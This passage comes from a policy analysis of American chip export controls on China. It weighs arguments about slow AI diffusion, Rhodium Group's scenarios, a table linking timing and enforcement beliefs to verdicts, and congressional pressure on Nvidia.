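Huang also assumes that China will stay dependent on American chips if it can buy them, although Beijing is already limiting those purchases. The belief that there is no urgency also suits his company, which wants to sell more chips. In his Senate statement, Huang calls winning the AI competition imperative for national security. That is hard to reconcile with indifference to who leads in the next few years, although someone who expects a long contest could hold both views.

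### Researchers who expect slow diffusion

Some researchers outside the chip industry also doubt that the first country to build a powerful model will gain a decisive advantage. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations take decades to absorb a major new technology, because they have to redesign their work around it and, in risky uses, show that it is safe. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained economic power from past industrial revolutions mainly by spreading new technologies widely, rather than by inventing them first.

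Bauschard similarly argues that a country needs minerals, energy, factories and trained engineers to turn a better model into military power such as drones, and China is strong in several of these. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces much of the current contest to the belief that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI will win. If that belief is wrong, the controls put too much weight on a short period.

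The objection is that AI research may not need to wait for society to adapt. A few companies with their own data centres can automate their own work while hospitals and factories are still deciding what to buy. Anthropic also thinks governments could deploy some new military capabilities within weeks. AI could therefore spread slowly through the economy while making fast and dangerous progress in areas such as hacking.

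Chip controls still matter if AI diffuses slowly, because a country needs chips to run AI throughout its economy. But slow diffusion makes industrial capacity in the 2030s more important. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's protected home market and huge production capacity let its companies cut costs and fund research on a scale that no single Western market can match. It recommends that America and its allies combine their demand and production, which they could do whether or not they sold chips to China.

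### Which beliefs lead to which verdict

The disagreement is about when the lead matters most, whether tighter controls push China to expand its own chip production much more than it otherwise would, and how well Washington can enforce the controls.

| When the lead matters most | Do controls cause a strong Chinese ramp? | Enforcement | Verdict on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Either way | Strict | The controls widen it when it counts |
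| Before 2030 | Either way | Leaky | The controls widen it slightly, and protecting methods may matter more |
| In the 2030s | No | Strict | The controls widen it for as long as Chinese factories stay behind |
| In the 2030s | No | Leaky | The controls make little lasting difference |
| In the 2030s | Yes | Strict | The controls widen it at first and may erode it later |
| In the 2030s | Yes | Leaky | The controls probably erode it |

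The dispute over whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking hardly matters to someone who expects a decisive period before 2030. On Rhodium's figures, strict enforcement does at least as well as a looser policy through 2030, even if the critics are entirely right about its effect on Chinese factories. The critics' case for a looser policy therefore depends on what happens after 2030. Someone who sees a substantial chance of either period being decisive has to weigh a fairly certain near-term advantage against a later loss that is much harder to estimate.

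Delays in enforcement also matter more if the lead has to count soon. If the decisive period is 2027 or 2028, a year spent arguing over a rule uses up much of the time in which the rule could help, but a year matters little if the contest lasts for decades.

The last row is the worst for the United States, because Chinese companies get American compute while Chinese chipmakers get customers and state support. Leaks probably weaken that support for now, but threats of a cutoff can sustain it even when Washington does not carry them out.

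Congress appears to want strict enforcement. Hendrix reports that at the December hearing, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", and the committee's senior Democrat was just as critical of the sales. Huang's standing has also suffered. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* reports that he resigned in November 2026 and returned as chief executive on the 23rd. But Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Beijing would meanwhile continue its drive for self-reliance.
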